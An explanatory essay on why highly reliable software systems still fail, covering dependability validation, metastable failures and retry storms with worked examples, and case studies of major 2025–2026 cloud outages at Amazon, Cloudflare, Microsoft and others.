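One reply is to prove mathematically that the software is correct. A proof covers every input, including those that no test would reach. *Design for Validation* recommends designing systems from the start so that engineers can rigorously validate them, and so that their reliability does not depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. Littlewood and Strigini objected that proofs can contain mistakes. More fundamentally, a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. For example, a program can correctly implement a specification that omits leap years.

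Proof is still useful because it gives an engineer grounds to believe that a small program contains no defects at all, which no amount of testing could show. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to use that belief. Suppose tests support the claim that a complex safety system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. A much simpler backup runs beside it, and an assessor is 99 percent sure that the backup has no defects. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails and the backup has a defect, so the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 100, or one in a million.

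This multiplication is safer than multiplying two failure rates, because a hard input can make two imperfect programs fail together but cannot put a defect into a program that has none. The 99 percent is the weak point because it is a judgement. If both systems follow the same mistaken specification, the assessor could be wrong about both for the same reason.

Another reply is to cite evidence from before the system existed, such as the developer's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such a record justifies when nothing else is known. After n successes in n projects, the probability that the next succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 percent after ten. The remaining 8 percent chance of falling short is far too high for a target of one in a billion. Developers also rarely know whether their earlier products met such a target.

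Complex systems can be extremely reliable in practice. According to Littlewood and Strigini, American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990. AT&T's collapse that day lasted nine hours, as much downtime as the limit allowed in 180 years, although individual switches repeatedly went down and came back during that time. Most of the good record came from software that AT&T had replaced a month earlier.

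In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their main argument and stand by it, but deny ever setting a numerical limit for all software. They write that fast computers can now simulate enormous numbers of tests, so the doubt is now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

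A designer can also avoid needing such extreme reliability from any one program. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to add a separate safety system. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million demands if their failures were independent, but about once in 200,000 if they shared 5 percent of their failures.

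## Models of feedback loops that outlast their trigger

Some outages continue after everything that broke is working again, as AT&T's did in 1990. Redundancy calculations do not cover such outages, because they deal with how likely parts are to break. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern and described it in general terms in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). In a *metastable failure*, a trigger such as a burst of traffic pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. They wrote that such failures are "much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict".

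Metastable failures were known before they had that name. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, recommended the paper that introduced the term but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such failures well. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) note in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* that programmers had also met them, under names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral".

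Huang and colleagues also explain why operators accept the risk. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second. Engineers add a cache, a fast store of recent answers, which handles nine in ten requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to a database built for 300. Such a system is *vulnerable*, meaning that it can handle its normal load but a trigger could push it into a metastable failure. Operators choose to run it this way because the alternative is a database ten times as large. Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, adds that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible.

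### A retry storm in numbers

Client programs usually resend a request if no answer arrives in time. This helps when a message is lost, but it adds work when the server is merely slow. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated this effect in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. Their server can answer 35 requests in each step of simulated time, and clients send 30 new ones, which leaves room for five more. Clients resend an unanswered request every four steps.

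If P requests are waiting, about a quarter of them come due for resending in each step. Their retries use up the spare capacity when

P / 4 = 35 − 30, so P = 20.

| Requests waiting | Retries per step | New requests plus retries | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 33 | Shrinks by 2 a step |
| 20 | 5 | 35 | Stays the same |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | Grows by 5 a step |

In the last row, the clients' own demand is back to normal, but the queue is growing, so more requests wait and trigger more retries.

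The real tipping point comes later and more abruptly than in this simplified calculation, which assumes that the waiting requests have already been resent for some time. A server that answers 35 requests a step would clear 20 new ones before any of them was due to be resent. If the server answers messages in order of arrival, no request waits four steps until the queue reaches about 4 × 35 = 140 messages. Beyond that point, every new request goes out at least twice, and the load jumps from 30 a step to about 60.

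Whether the queue clears after a surge can therefore depend on how long the surge lasts. Suppose clients send 60 requests a step for four steps. The queue grows by 25 a step to 100, no request waits long enough to be retried, and the backlog is gone 20 steps after the surge ends. If the same surge lasts eight steps, the queue reaches 200 and retries begin. The queue then keeps growing even though clients have gone back to sending 30 new requests a step.

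In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulation, the system recovered by itself after a safe surge, but after an unsafe one the backlog grew without limit and useful work collapsed. Although the server was still as busy as before, more and more of the messages it answered were copies of requests it had already handled.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model small enough to follow by hand. A server handles three requests a round. When more than four are waiting, clients send a copy of each request beyond the fourth, up to three copies a round. After a single burst of eight requests, the number waiting goes 8, 5, 5, 3, 1, 0. After a burst of ten, it falls to seven and stays there permanently, even with no new requests, because each round the server clears three requests and the clients send three copies.

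They also proved that, in models of this kind, a metastable failure requires a feedback loop. Without a loop, the output depends only on the last few rounds of input, so any burst eventually stops affecting the system. But a loop is not enough to cause a metastable failure. An ordinary queue has a loop, because its length depends on its earlier length, yet it still drains after a burst.

### Sound parts that destabilise each other

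Huang and colleagues explained metastable failures as overload that sustains itself. They classified triggers by whether they added work or reduced the system's capacity to do it, and classified the feedback loops the same way. Farahbakhsh and colleagues objected in 2026 that this explanation describes the symptoms, and they based their own on the system's components.

They give each part a number for how far it is from a good state. For the server, this is the number of queued requests beyond what it can answer in one step. For the clients, it is the number of unanswered requests above a suggested cutoff of 20, the same figure that the simple sum gives. A part's own actions never raise its number. The server works through its queue, and the clients cross off requests as answers arrive. A part is *stabilising* if it reaches its good state and stays there as long as its surroundings behave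 well. For this, the server needs to receive fewer than 35 messages a step, and the clients need answers to arrive faster than they send new requests.

Once engineers connect the clients and the server, each affects the conditions the other runs in. The clients resend late requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server answers the oldest message first, and if that message is a copy of a request it has already answered, the answer doesn't help the clients. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call a loop of parts that can harm one another in this way a *metastable fault*. A system can run for years with this kind of latent defect. It causes a failure only if the harmful actions keep happening before the helpful ones, which depends on timers, queues and the order in which machines do their work. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions of their model, no metastable failure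 can occur without such a fault.

Parts of a system can form a feedback loop without exchanging messages. In one reported incident, an air conditioner failed and a server's processor overheated. A temperature-management program put the server to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work, so it overheated again, and the cycle repeated. Both programs worked as designed, but they affected each other through heat, which designers rarely include in a model.

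Engineers can sometimes remove the feedback loop. When a cache loses its contents, it should refill as answers come back from the database. But without the cache, the database is so overloaded and slow that the web server gives up on requests before it can store the answers, so the cache stays empty and the overload continues. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the web server pick a few requests at random and never give up on them. Those answers always reach the cache, which then refills. Retry storms are harder to eliminate because resending and queueing are both there for good reasons.

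### Servers that kept going to sleep

Overload is easy to recognise as slow answers and little useful work. Farahbakhsh and colleagues obtained an internal report of an incident that looked different, at a large commercial gaming platform that they do not name. A manager program there kept a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it was alive. If a heartbeat was late, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one. Then several servers crashed:

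1. The remaining servers had more work each and became overloaded.
2. The manager noticed the crashes and ordered idle servers to wake, which took time.
3. Meanwhile, the overloaded servers were too busy to send their heartbeats. The manager took them for dead and put them to sleep, which took effect much faster than waking did.
4. The replacements woke to find too few other servers active. They became overloaded and missed their own heartbeats.

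The number of active servers rose and fell indefinitely, even after the crashed machines had recovered. Lost messages and queueing delays were not involved. A missing heartbeat can mean that a server has crashed or that it is busy, and replacing the server is the right response only if it has crashed.

Overload was still one link in this loop, so the case does not refute the older account. But engineers watching for a lasting slowdown could easily have misread a server count that kept rising and falling. The newer account also leads to a more specific remedy. Cutting traffic might have calmed the servers, but the manager could have avoided the problem by reordering its commands. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' proposed redesign, the manager delays each sleep command for longer than a server's wake time plus the wait for a heartbeat, so replacements are running before any server goes to sleep.

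The delay presumably keeps servers that really are faulty in service longer, and somebody has to measure how long waking takes. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that the redesigned manager always recovers, but only in a simplified model of the platform in which, for example, overload disappears as soon as enough servers are active.

### Predicting which settings are dangerous

These accounts explain how a loop works, but an operator also needs to know whether a particular system is vulnerable and how long it would take to recover. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, built a mathematical model to estimate both. It tracks the number of requests in the system and the number waiting for a retry. For every combination of the two, it gives the rates at which requests arrive, finish, are retried or expire. The model is a continuous-time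 Markov chain, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state.

In one model, a server handles 10 requests a second on average and clients send 9.5. A client waits nine seconds for an answer and retries up to three times. In a simulation, demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after demand returned to normal. When the operator cut incoming requests to 8 a second, the queue cleared quickly. Without retries, this kind of queue cannot get stuck, because it drains if requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them and grows otherwise.

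The model also shows how the danger varies with each setting. In this example, the system became vulnerable once its queue could hold more than about 90 requests. The server handles 10 requests a second, so it takes nine seconds to clear 90, and clients start to resend after nine seconds.

A longer queue can do harm, even in a system with plenty of spare capacity. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that could handle 10 requests a second but normally received only 5, with clients that waited five seconds before resending. After a ten-minute surge, the system recovered if its queue was limited to 35 requests but stayed overloaded if the limit was 150. A request at the back of the shorter queue waits 3.5 seconds, but one at the back of the longer queue waits about 15, so the client resends it before the server reaches it. A firm could therefore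 make itself more vulnerable if it saw a rival turn customers away and lengthened its own queues to avoid doing the same.

Alvaro and colleagues' predictions cover only systems in which clients send requests and servers answer them. They assume that the gaps between requests, and the times needed to answer them, follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. They also average over retries instead of following each one. The model's results therefore differed from those of their more detailed simulation, so they had to calibrate it. In the main example, they got a good match by setting the model's timeout to 10.54 seconds instead of the actual nine.

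The simulation is an approximation too. When Isaacs and colleagues ran a dummy service on real cloud infrastructure, retries' share of requests after the surge was 20 percent higher than in the simulation. They say that these results have little practical value until a stress test of the actual system confirms them.

The models also differ on whether a stuck system ever recovers. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, a retry storm grows forever because clients never stop retrying. Alvaro and colleagues proved that a full queue in their model always drains eventually, but this can take so long that an operator may not notice the difference. In a two-server example based on an industrial service, the second server could handle 2.8 requests a second and new requests arrived at only 0.5 a second. They estimated that this system could take about 10 million seconds, nearly four months, to settle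 down.

### Remedies and what they cost

With the figures from the retry storm, four remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Why it works at 35 answers and 30 new requests a step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shed load | With fewer new requests, the server has time to clear the backlog | Some customers get no service |
| Limit retries | A cap of 3 retries a step fits within the spare capacity of 5 | Some requests fail that a retry would have saved |
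| Wait longer between retries | Retries become rare enough for the server to catch up | Recovery from a lost message takes longer |
| Serve original requests before retries | The server answers all 30 new requests and still has room for 5 from the backlog | The server must be able to tell copies from originals |

Shedding load is the most common emergency measure in the incidents that Huang and colleagues collected, but it can mean refusing a considerable share of requests. In Alvaro and colleagues' example, cutting the load from 9.5 requests a second to 8 meant refusing nearly one in six.

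A limit on retries can operate all the time. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, describes one in which the client keeps a bucket of tokens. Each successful request might add a tenth of a token, and each retry uses a whole one, so thirty successes per step would allow three retries. When requests start to fail, the client gains fewer tokens and can make fewer retries. The bucket needs a maximum size, or months of good service would allow a very large burst of retries.

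Giving up retries during an overload may do very little harm. In *RetryGuard*, Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) tested an Amazon database that was slow to expand when demand jumped. Amazon's oldest retry policy made about two retries per request, and 19.8 percent of requests still failed. The researchers' own system, which switches retries off when failures persist but lets first attempts through, made almost no retries, and 18.8 percent of requests failed. The old policy cost ten times as much in computing charges. But the overload in this kind of test ends when the database finishes expanding, so although the experiment shows that retries were useless during an overload, it doesn't show that limiting them can break a permanent loop.

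A *circuit breaker* is blunter, stopping all calls to a service once failures pass some threshold, such as 10 percent. An article from the IEEE Computer Society warns that this gives the system two ways of behaving, which makes it hard to test. The breaker can also slow recovery by blocking requests that the struggling service could have handled.

Engineers disagree most about whether waiting longer between retries helps. In *exponential backoff*, a client multiplies its wait after each failure, for example from 4 steps to 8 and then 16. Farahbakhsh and colleagues conclude that backoff eliminates their retry storm. In a later post, Brooker (2022) argued that backoff only defers work, and that it helps against lasting overload only when there are few clients and each finishes one request before starting the next.

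The disagreement seems to depend on which timeout new requests start with. Farahbakhsh and colleagues treat the whole client side as one program, which lengthens its timeout until the server catches up. If new requests also start with the longer timeout, the retries eventually stop. But if each new request starts with a four-step wait, the 30 that arrive in every step will keep producing about 30 first retries, and the backlog will keep growing. Brooker had in mind something closer to many independent clients that do not share information about failures.

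Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer serving original requests before retries, because this can break the loop without making clients wait longer. Clients must label their retries for this to work. Neither this nor any retry policy helps if new requests alone exceed 35 a step. The operator must then add capacity or reject some requests.

### Why each part passes its own test

Suppose engineers test the server alone. A test program sends 60 requests a step for eight steps and then drops back to 30. The queue rises to 200, falls by 5 a step and is empty 40 steps later. The server passes because the test program never resends requests. The engineers then test the client software against a dummy server that loses a few messages and answers the rest at once. The clients resend the lost messages, receive their answers and stop, so they pass too. Both results are correct, but when the engineers connect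 the clients to the real server, the same eight-step surge starts a retry storm that never ends.

Testing either part more thoroughly would not reveal this failure, because it depends on how the two parts react to each other. A test of one part has to simulate the other, and these tests used a traffic generator that did not react to slow answers and a server that was never slow. The gaming platform's manager would likewise have passed a test in which every unresponsive server had really crashed.

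Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose checking the connections instead. For each pair of connected parts, engineers ask whether anything the first part normally does could push the second further from its good state, or keep it from getting closer. They then look for a loop of such effects. A program can do much of this without running the whole system. However, it can only check connections that somebody has described, and few engineers would have described heat as a connection between the temperature manager and the load balancer.

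Testing the connected system can still miss the loop. The system that failed under an eight-step surge would have passed with a four-step surge, and with a shorter queue it might have passed both tests. Isaacs and colleagues say that testing alone rarely finds metastable failures because engineers would have to cover a huge number of settings and the random timing of requests. A single load test can take a day or more to set up and run, so the researchers use the faster models to choose which settings to test.

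## What operators' own incident reports and surveys of incidents show

Companies also describe feedback loops like these in their own outage reports. In October 2025, such a loop kept part of Amazon's cloud from recovering for about three hours after engineers had repaired the original fault. That fault came from an interaction between programs that Amazon ran in parallel so that the system would keep working if one failed.

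### Amazon: three updaters and one deleted record

DynamoDB is a database service that Amazon rents to customers and uses to store data for many of its own services. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book, which returns the numeric addresses of machines that can take the request. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so Amazon uses software to update them. A planner program regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three updater programs, each in a separate group of data centres, pick up the latest plan and write it into DNS.

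Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two of the updaters got in each other's way:

1. The first updater checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true, and started to apply it. Then it met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans, and the second updater quickly applied one of them to every name.
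3. The first updater finally reached DynamoDB's main name for the Virginia region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
4. The second updater finished and ran a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, so DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address.
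5. With the live plan missing, none of the updaters could apply another. People had to repair the record by hand.

Running three updaters protected Amazon against a crashed updater, but it also introduced a failure mode, a race between at least two of them, that could hardly have occurred with only one. None of the three crashed, so a calculation of the chance that all of them would crash would not have accounted for this failure.

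The database was reachable again in just under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half.

Most of the rest involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its manager programs hold a lease on every physical server and check on each one every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases slowly ran out while the database was unreachable. Customers' existing machines kept running, but EC2 does not start new ones on a server without a lease. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the managers began renewing leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the managers queued more. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It was also a metastable failure, because it continued after the database had recovered.

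Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this. Its engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they reduced the incoming work and began restarting selected managers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

The delay had left a backlog in another system, which sends each new virtual server its network settings, so new servers started without working connections. Amazon's load balancers test the machines behind them and take failing ones out of service. Healthy machines began to fail one test and pass the next, so they were repeatedly removed and restored. This switching overloaded the testing system and delayed its tests. The delays triggered an automatic failover away from whole groups of data centres, which removed more healthy capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped.

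One smaller failure shows that designers can plan for a system to stop responding but overlook the possibility that it will respond incorrectly. Amazon's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but it relied on a system that holds account details. Its designers had arranged for the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond. During the outage, the system returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

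Amazon switched off the planner and updaters worldwide until it could fix the race condition between them. It also promised to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, test the lease recovery, and limit incoming work when queues grow long. The cap will presumably have a drawback when a large share of the machines really are broken, because the load balancer will keep sending them traffic.

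### Cloudflare: one file on every machine

The Cloudflare outage that took X down came four weeks later and involved neither a race condition nor a failed machine. Cloudflare's network checks whether each request to a customer's site comes from a person or a program, using a machine-learning model and a file that lists the traits, or features, the model uses. Software rebuilds the file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in the network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

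On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the file, according to the account Cloudflare (2025) published that day. The program that built the file requested a list of columns without specifying a database. Before the change it had access to only one database, but afterwards it had access to two and listed columns twice. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200 so that it could allocate memory in advance. The new file exceeded that limit. The code had been written as if this could never happen, so the program handling the traffic crashed.

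Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives 120, well under 200. Either the list more than tripled or 60 is a count of something other than rows in the file.

Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but this normally sensible precaution didn't limit the damage, because any updated part of the database could produce a file that went to every machine. It also made the fault harder to diagnose. The software built a new file every five minutes, which was good or bad depending on which part of the database had answered, so the whole network recovered and then failed again. The engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion seemed to be confirmed when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time. They stopped new files from going out almost three hours after the first errors.

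ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also saw errors start at about 11:30 UTC. The type of errors suggested failing servers rather than a broken network. This supports Cloudflare's account of where the trouble was, though outside measurements cannot confirm the cause.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one when a bad file disrupted both, which accidentally tested whether different designs fail together. The new version crashed and returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, which marks a visitor as a program, so sites that blocked programs would have turned away many real people. Having two versions did spare some customers, because sites on the old version that did not use the scores saw no effect.

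Once the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded Cloudflare's control panel and slowed it down for most of an hour.

Among other changes, Cloudflare promised to treat configuration files that it generates itself as cautiously as files from users. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes another Cloudflare outage, in February 2026. A clean-up job for removing unused blocks of customers' internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove them all, and withdrew about 1,100 before engineers stopped it. This was a different system, and Cloudflare had had only three months to overhaul a worldwide network. But the fault was closely related to the one in November, because both times a program acted on bad input from inside the company without checking it.

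### Microsoft: a fix that waited four months

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost a full day. Teams, Copilot and many other services had trouble too. All traffic to Exchange Online passes through a large group of servers that Microsoft calls a networking gateway. In July, the company had installed a Windows update on these servers to fix an earlier problem, and the update contained a latent defect.

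Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), describes the defect as *lock contention*. Programs running at the same time often take turns using a shared resource by locking it. If too many need it at once, they spend their time waiting. A machine with more processor cores runs more programs at once, so more of them may have to wait. Microsoft's laboratory had tested the update on older, weaker hardware with fewer cores and, as Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds, with different traffic. The tests found no problems, and Microsoft then installed the update over several weeks. It ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months.

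| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves automatically onto the gateway that Exchange Online uses |
| 16:20 | Engineers receive an alert as American traffic nears its daily peak |
| 19:20 | They have worked out that traffic is normal and that servers are missing |
| 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass faulty components have not worked |
| 13 November, 07:20 | They begin to restore the code from before July |
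| 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
| 16:10 | The disruption ends |

Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service that day. If the load was spread evenly, each remaining server had about 16 percent more to do. When some of them locked up, Microsoft's traffic management sent their users to healthy servers, as usual, and those locked up too. In under two hours more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding, which would have left each of the rest with about five times its normal load. Microsoft divides the gateway into separate units to keep a failure in one region from reaching the others, but this did not work because of what it called "a separate issue".

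Restarting a server did little good because the waiting traffic immediately overloaded it. Months without trouble had made the update look safe, but by then it was too old for the rollback tools to undo.

Microsoft had a second gateway of a different design, which Teams had been using until that morning. But Exchange Online is too big to move there, so the second gateway could not serve as a backup for email. Teams made matters worse when it switched to the gateway email was using and added its load there, which shows how a failover that protects one service can trigger a failure in another.

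Microsoft's final report, *Post Incident Report* (2026), followed on 20 November. Its executive summary names the defect as the cause and lists three conditions that exposed it: the reduced capacity, the arrival of Teams and the American peak. Microsoft maintains that these three together were within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect. That may well be right, but it is also the explanation that requires the least change from Microsoft, because it attributes the outage to one bad update. The failed barriers between regions and the lack of an alternative for Exchange Online would make the next defect just as dangerous. Microsoft does seem to be addressing more than the update, since its planned improvements run into 2027, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

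### Do reliable systems fail through their protections?

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, had noticed something similar in older outages. In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, he proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either someone trying to deal with a minor incident by hand or unexpected behavior in a subsystem that existed mainly to improve reliability. His examples all came from Amazon. In 2012 a program that monitored the health of storage servers leaked memory, and in 2015 healthy storage servers took themselves out of service. In 2017 the S3 storage service went down while an engineer was looking into a slow billing system.

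The conjecture came from those outages, so it has to be tested on later ones. One that fits it closely began on 13 November 2026, the day after Microsoft's outage began, when the personnel and payroll service Workday locked out employees at about 11,500 businesses (Phillips, 2026, *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts*). Like many companies, Workday keeps a second site ready in case it loses the first. During a disaster recovery test, the second site touched live data, according to Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026). Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, writes that the site unexpectedly wrote to the production databases and left their data inconsistent.

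Amazon's outage fits the conjecture nearly as well. Microsoft's fits if the automatic rerouting counts, but the conjecture is about unexpected behaviour, and the rerouting did what its designers intended. Cloudflare's is doubtful because the subsystem that crashed was there for security. The permission change was part of an effort to improve both security and reliability, by keeping one user's bad query from affecting others, but it was neither a repair nor a protective subsystem.

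Four famous outages are a poor sample, and adding less convenient ones changes the conclusion. Hochstein's post lists nine incidents from six days in November 2026. Five of the companies (Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott) had released too little information to classify their incidents. The other four incidents were at Microsoft, Workday, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide when its telecommunications network became saturated, possibly because of a new router in Arkansas. The National Security Agency's internal network slowed down after a security patch.

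Haranas describes two more cloud outages from the same year. In March, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places. In October, an underground cable fault cut the main power to one of Google's London data centres. Google blamed the long interruption partly on a controller whose faulty logic did not check both the voltage and the actual position of a circuit breaker.

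Nine outages, including these and Cloudflare's clean-up job, have enough detail to classify. On a narrow reading, an outage counts only if a repair or a reliability measure started or spread it. A broad reading also counts outages in which either played some part, even by failing to act.

| Outage | Nearest thing to a repair or reliability measure | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
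| Amazon, October 2025 | Redundant updaters and health checks | Fits | Fits |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Permission change, made partly for reliability | Does not fit | Fits |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | None; the clean-up job was housekeeping | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Fire-fighting that added water damage | Does not fit | Fits |
| Google, October 2026 | Power controller that apparently failed to act | Does not fit | Fits |
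| Microsoft, November 2026 | Automatic rerouting | Fits | Fits |
| Aviation authority, November 2026 | None known | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Workday, November 2026 | Recovery site | Fits | Fits |
| National Security Agency, November 2026 | Patch, made for security | Does not fit | Fits |

The conjecture holds for three of the nine outages on the narrow reading and seven on the broad one. Someone else might classify one or two of them differently, and the nine are not a random sample, so neither figure estimates how often reliable systems fail this way. But the large difference between the figures is a reason to settle the definition before counting.

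The broad reading is also close to being true by definition. A reliable system has many protections, and if all of them had worked, the incident would have stayed small, so almost any major outage will involve a protection that failed to help. In another Microsoft 365 outage, a faulty configuration went out because the check meant to block it had a defect of its own, according to a Microsoft statement on Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage* page. That check failed to stop the harm but did not cause it, unlike a recovery site that corrupts the data it is meant to save.

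A list of major outages at reliable services, compiled without regard to cause, would count against the narrow version of the conjecture if fewer than half of the outages had started or spread through a repair or a protection. A majority would be weak evidence for it without a comparison. Suppose 60 percent of the software in a mature cloud service detects faults, moves traffic and restores data. If defects were scattered at random, about 60 percent of them would be in that software, so a majority of outages would involve it even if it were no more dangerous than the rest. The conjecture becomes interesting if that software's share of major outages is clearly higher than its share of the code, or of the changes engineers make to the code. None of these companies has published the figures needed for this comparison.

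There are two good reasons to expect it to be higher. Ordinary faults rarely grow into outages in a well-protected system, so the outages that remain more often have other causes. Protections also tend to be able to affect much of the system. A fault in a program that can remove any server from service could remove all of them, unlike a fault in a program that produces one customer's invoice.

Even if the conjecture is true, a company would not necessarily be safer with fewer protections. A health check might prevent 500 small outages over ten years and cause one large one. The company would publish a report on the large outage, but hardly anyone outside it would hear about the 500 that were prevented.

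### Counting causes across many outages

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, made the first careful count of why protected systems stop. He went through seven months of failures reported to Tandem Computers, which sold machines that kept running when a part broke. The reports covered more than 2,000 systems and over 10 million hours of running, and included 166 failures. About a third were early problems in new products. He set those aside, along with failures of disks that had no duplicate, and sorted the remaining 107 by cause.

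| Cause | Share of the 107 failures |
|---|---|
| Administration (maintenance, operation, configuration) | 42% |
| Software | 25% |
| Hardware | 18% |
| Environment (power, communications, buildings) | 14% |
| Unknown | 3% |

Gray estimated that the same systems had about 50,000 hardware faults in that time, of which fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. Because duplicate hardware worked so well, most of the remaining failures came from things Tandem could not duplicate, such as the person doing the maintenance. This is good evidence for part of the reasoning behind Hochstein's conjecture. The shares of failures by cause support the conjecture less, since maintenance and operation together made up 34 percent and not all of that was repair work. However, Gray assigned one main cause to each failure, counted small failures along with large ones, and would not have recorded a protection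 that helped spread a failure without being its main cause.

He also acknowledged that his data were incomplete. From interviews, he judged that customers reported about half of all failures, including nearly every one that was Tandem's fault but far fewer of their own. He guessed that he heard about only 30 percent of failures in customers' own programs, and that counting the missing ones would raise software's share of all failures from 25 to about 30 percent.

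Gray found that his figures supported contradictory advice. New and recently changed systems failed more often, which is a reason to leave a working system alone. But many outages came from known defects whose fixes nobody had installed, which is a reason to install fixes at once. For software, he recommended installing a fix only if the defect was causing outages, and otherwise waiting for the next major release and testing it carefully on the system where it would run. Microsoft's July 2026 update was also a fix, and its laboratory tests were not done on the hardware where it would run. Forty years after Gray's advice, waiting is harder to defend because known security holes attract attackers.

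Later surveys looked at different populations, so comparing their percentages with Gray's can't show a trend. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined user-reported failures in widely used data-storage and processing software. Most of the catastrophic ones came from mistakes in the code for handling errors that the software had already detected. Cloudflare's 2025 crash was of this type. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi et al., 2016) collected hundreds of outages from news stories and companies' public reports. It found that services with spare machines still went down because some step between noticing a failure and switching to the backup did not work. Both results favour the broad version of the conjecture, since error handling and failover are meant to make systems reliable.

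*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) notes that Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They searched specifically for this type of failure, so their study shows that such failures occur at many companies, but not what fraction of all outages they make up.

Hardly any of the failures that operators log would appear in a newspaper, so their counts are much higher than those of researchers who rely on the news. Borrill cites Meta's count of 419 interruptions in 54 days while it trained its Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours. In three months, ByteDance recorded 38,236 failures that produced error messages and 5,948 that did not. A survey that relied on error messages would have missed the second group, which was 13 percent of the total.

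The Uptime Institute, a research firm, surveys data-centre operators every year. In its 2026 survey, 57 percent said their most recent major outage had cost more than $100,000, according to Haranas. That figure depends on the operators' own estimates and on what each considers major, and it does not explain why systems fail.

### What companies leave out

Some companies publish no incident reports. Hochstein looked for a public report from Workday but found only customers' and journalists' accounts of what Workday had told them. Microsoft put its full report in a control panel that only customers' administrators can open. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, posted a shortened version on X with an apology (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*). Counts based on public reports therefore miss some companies.

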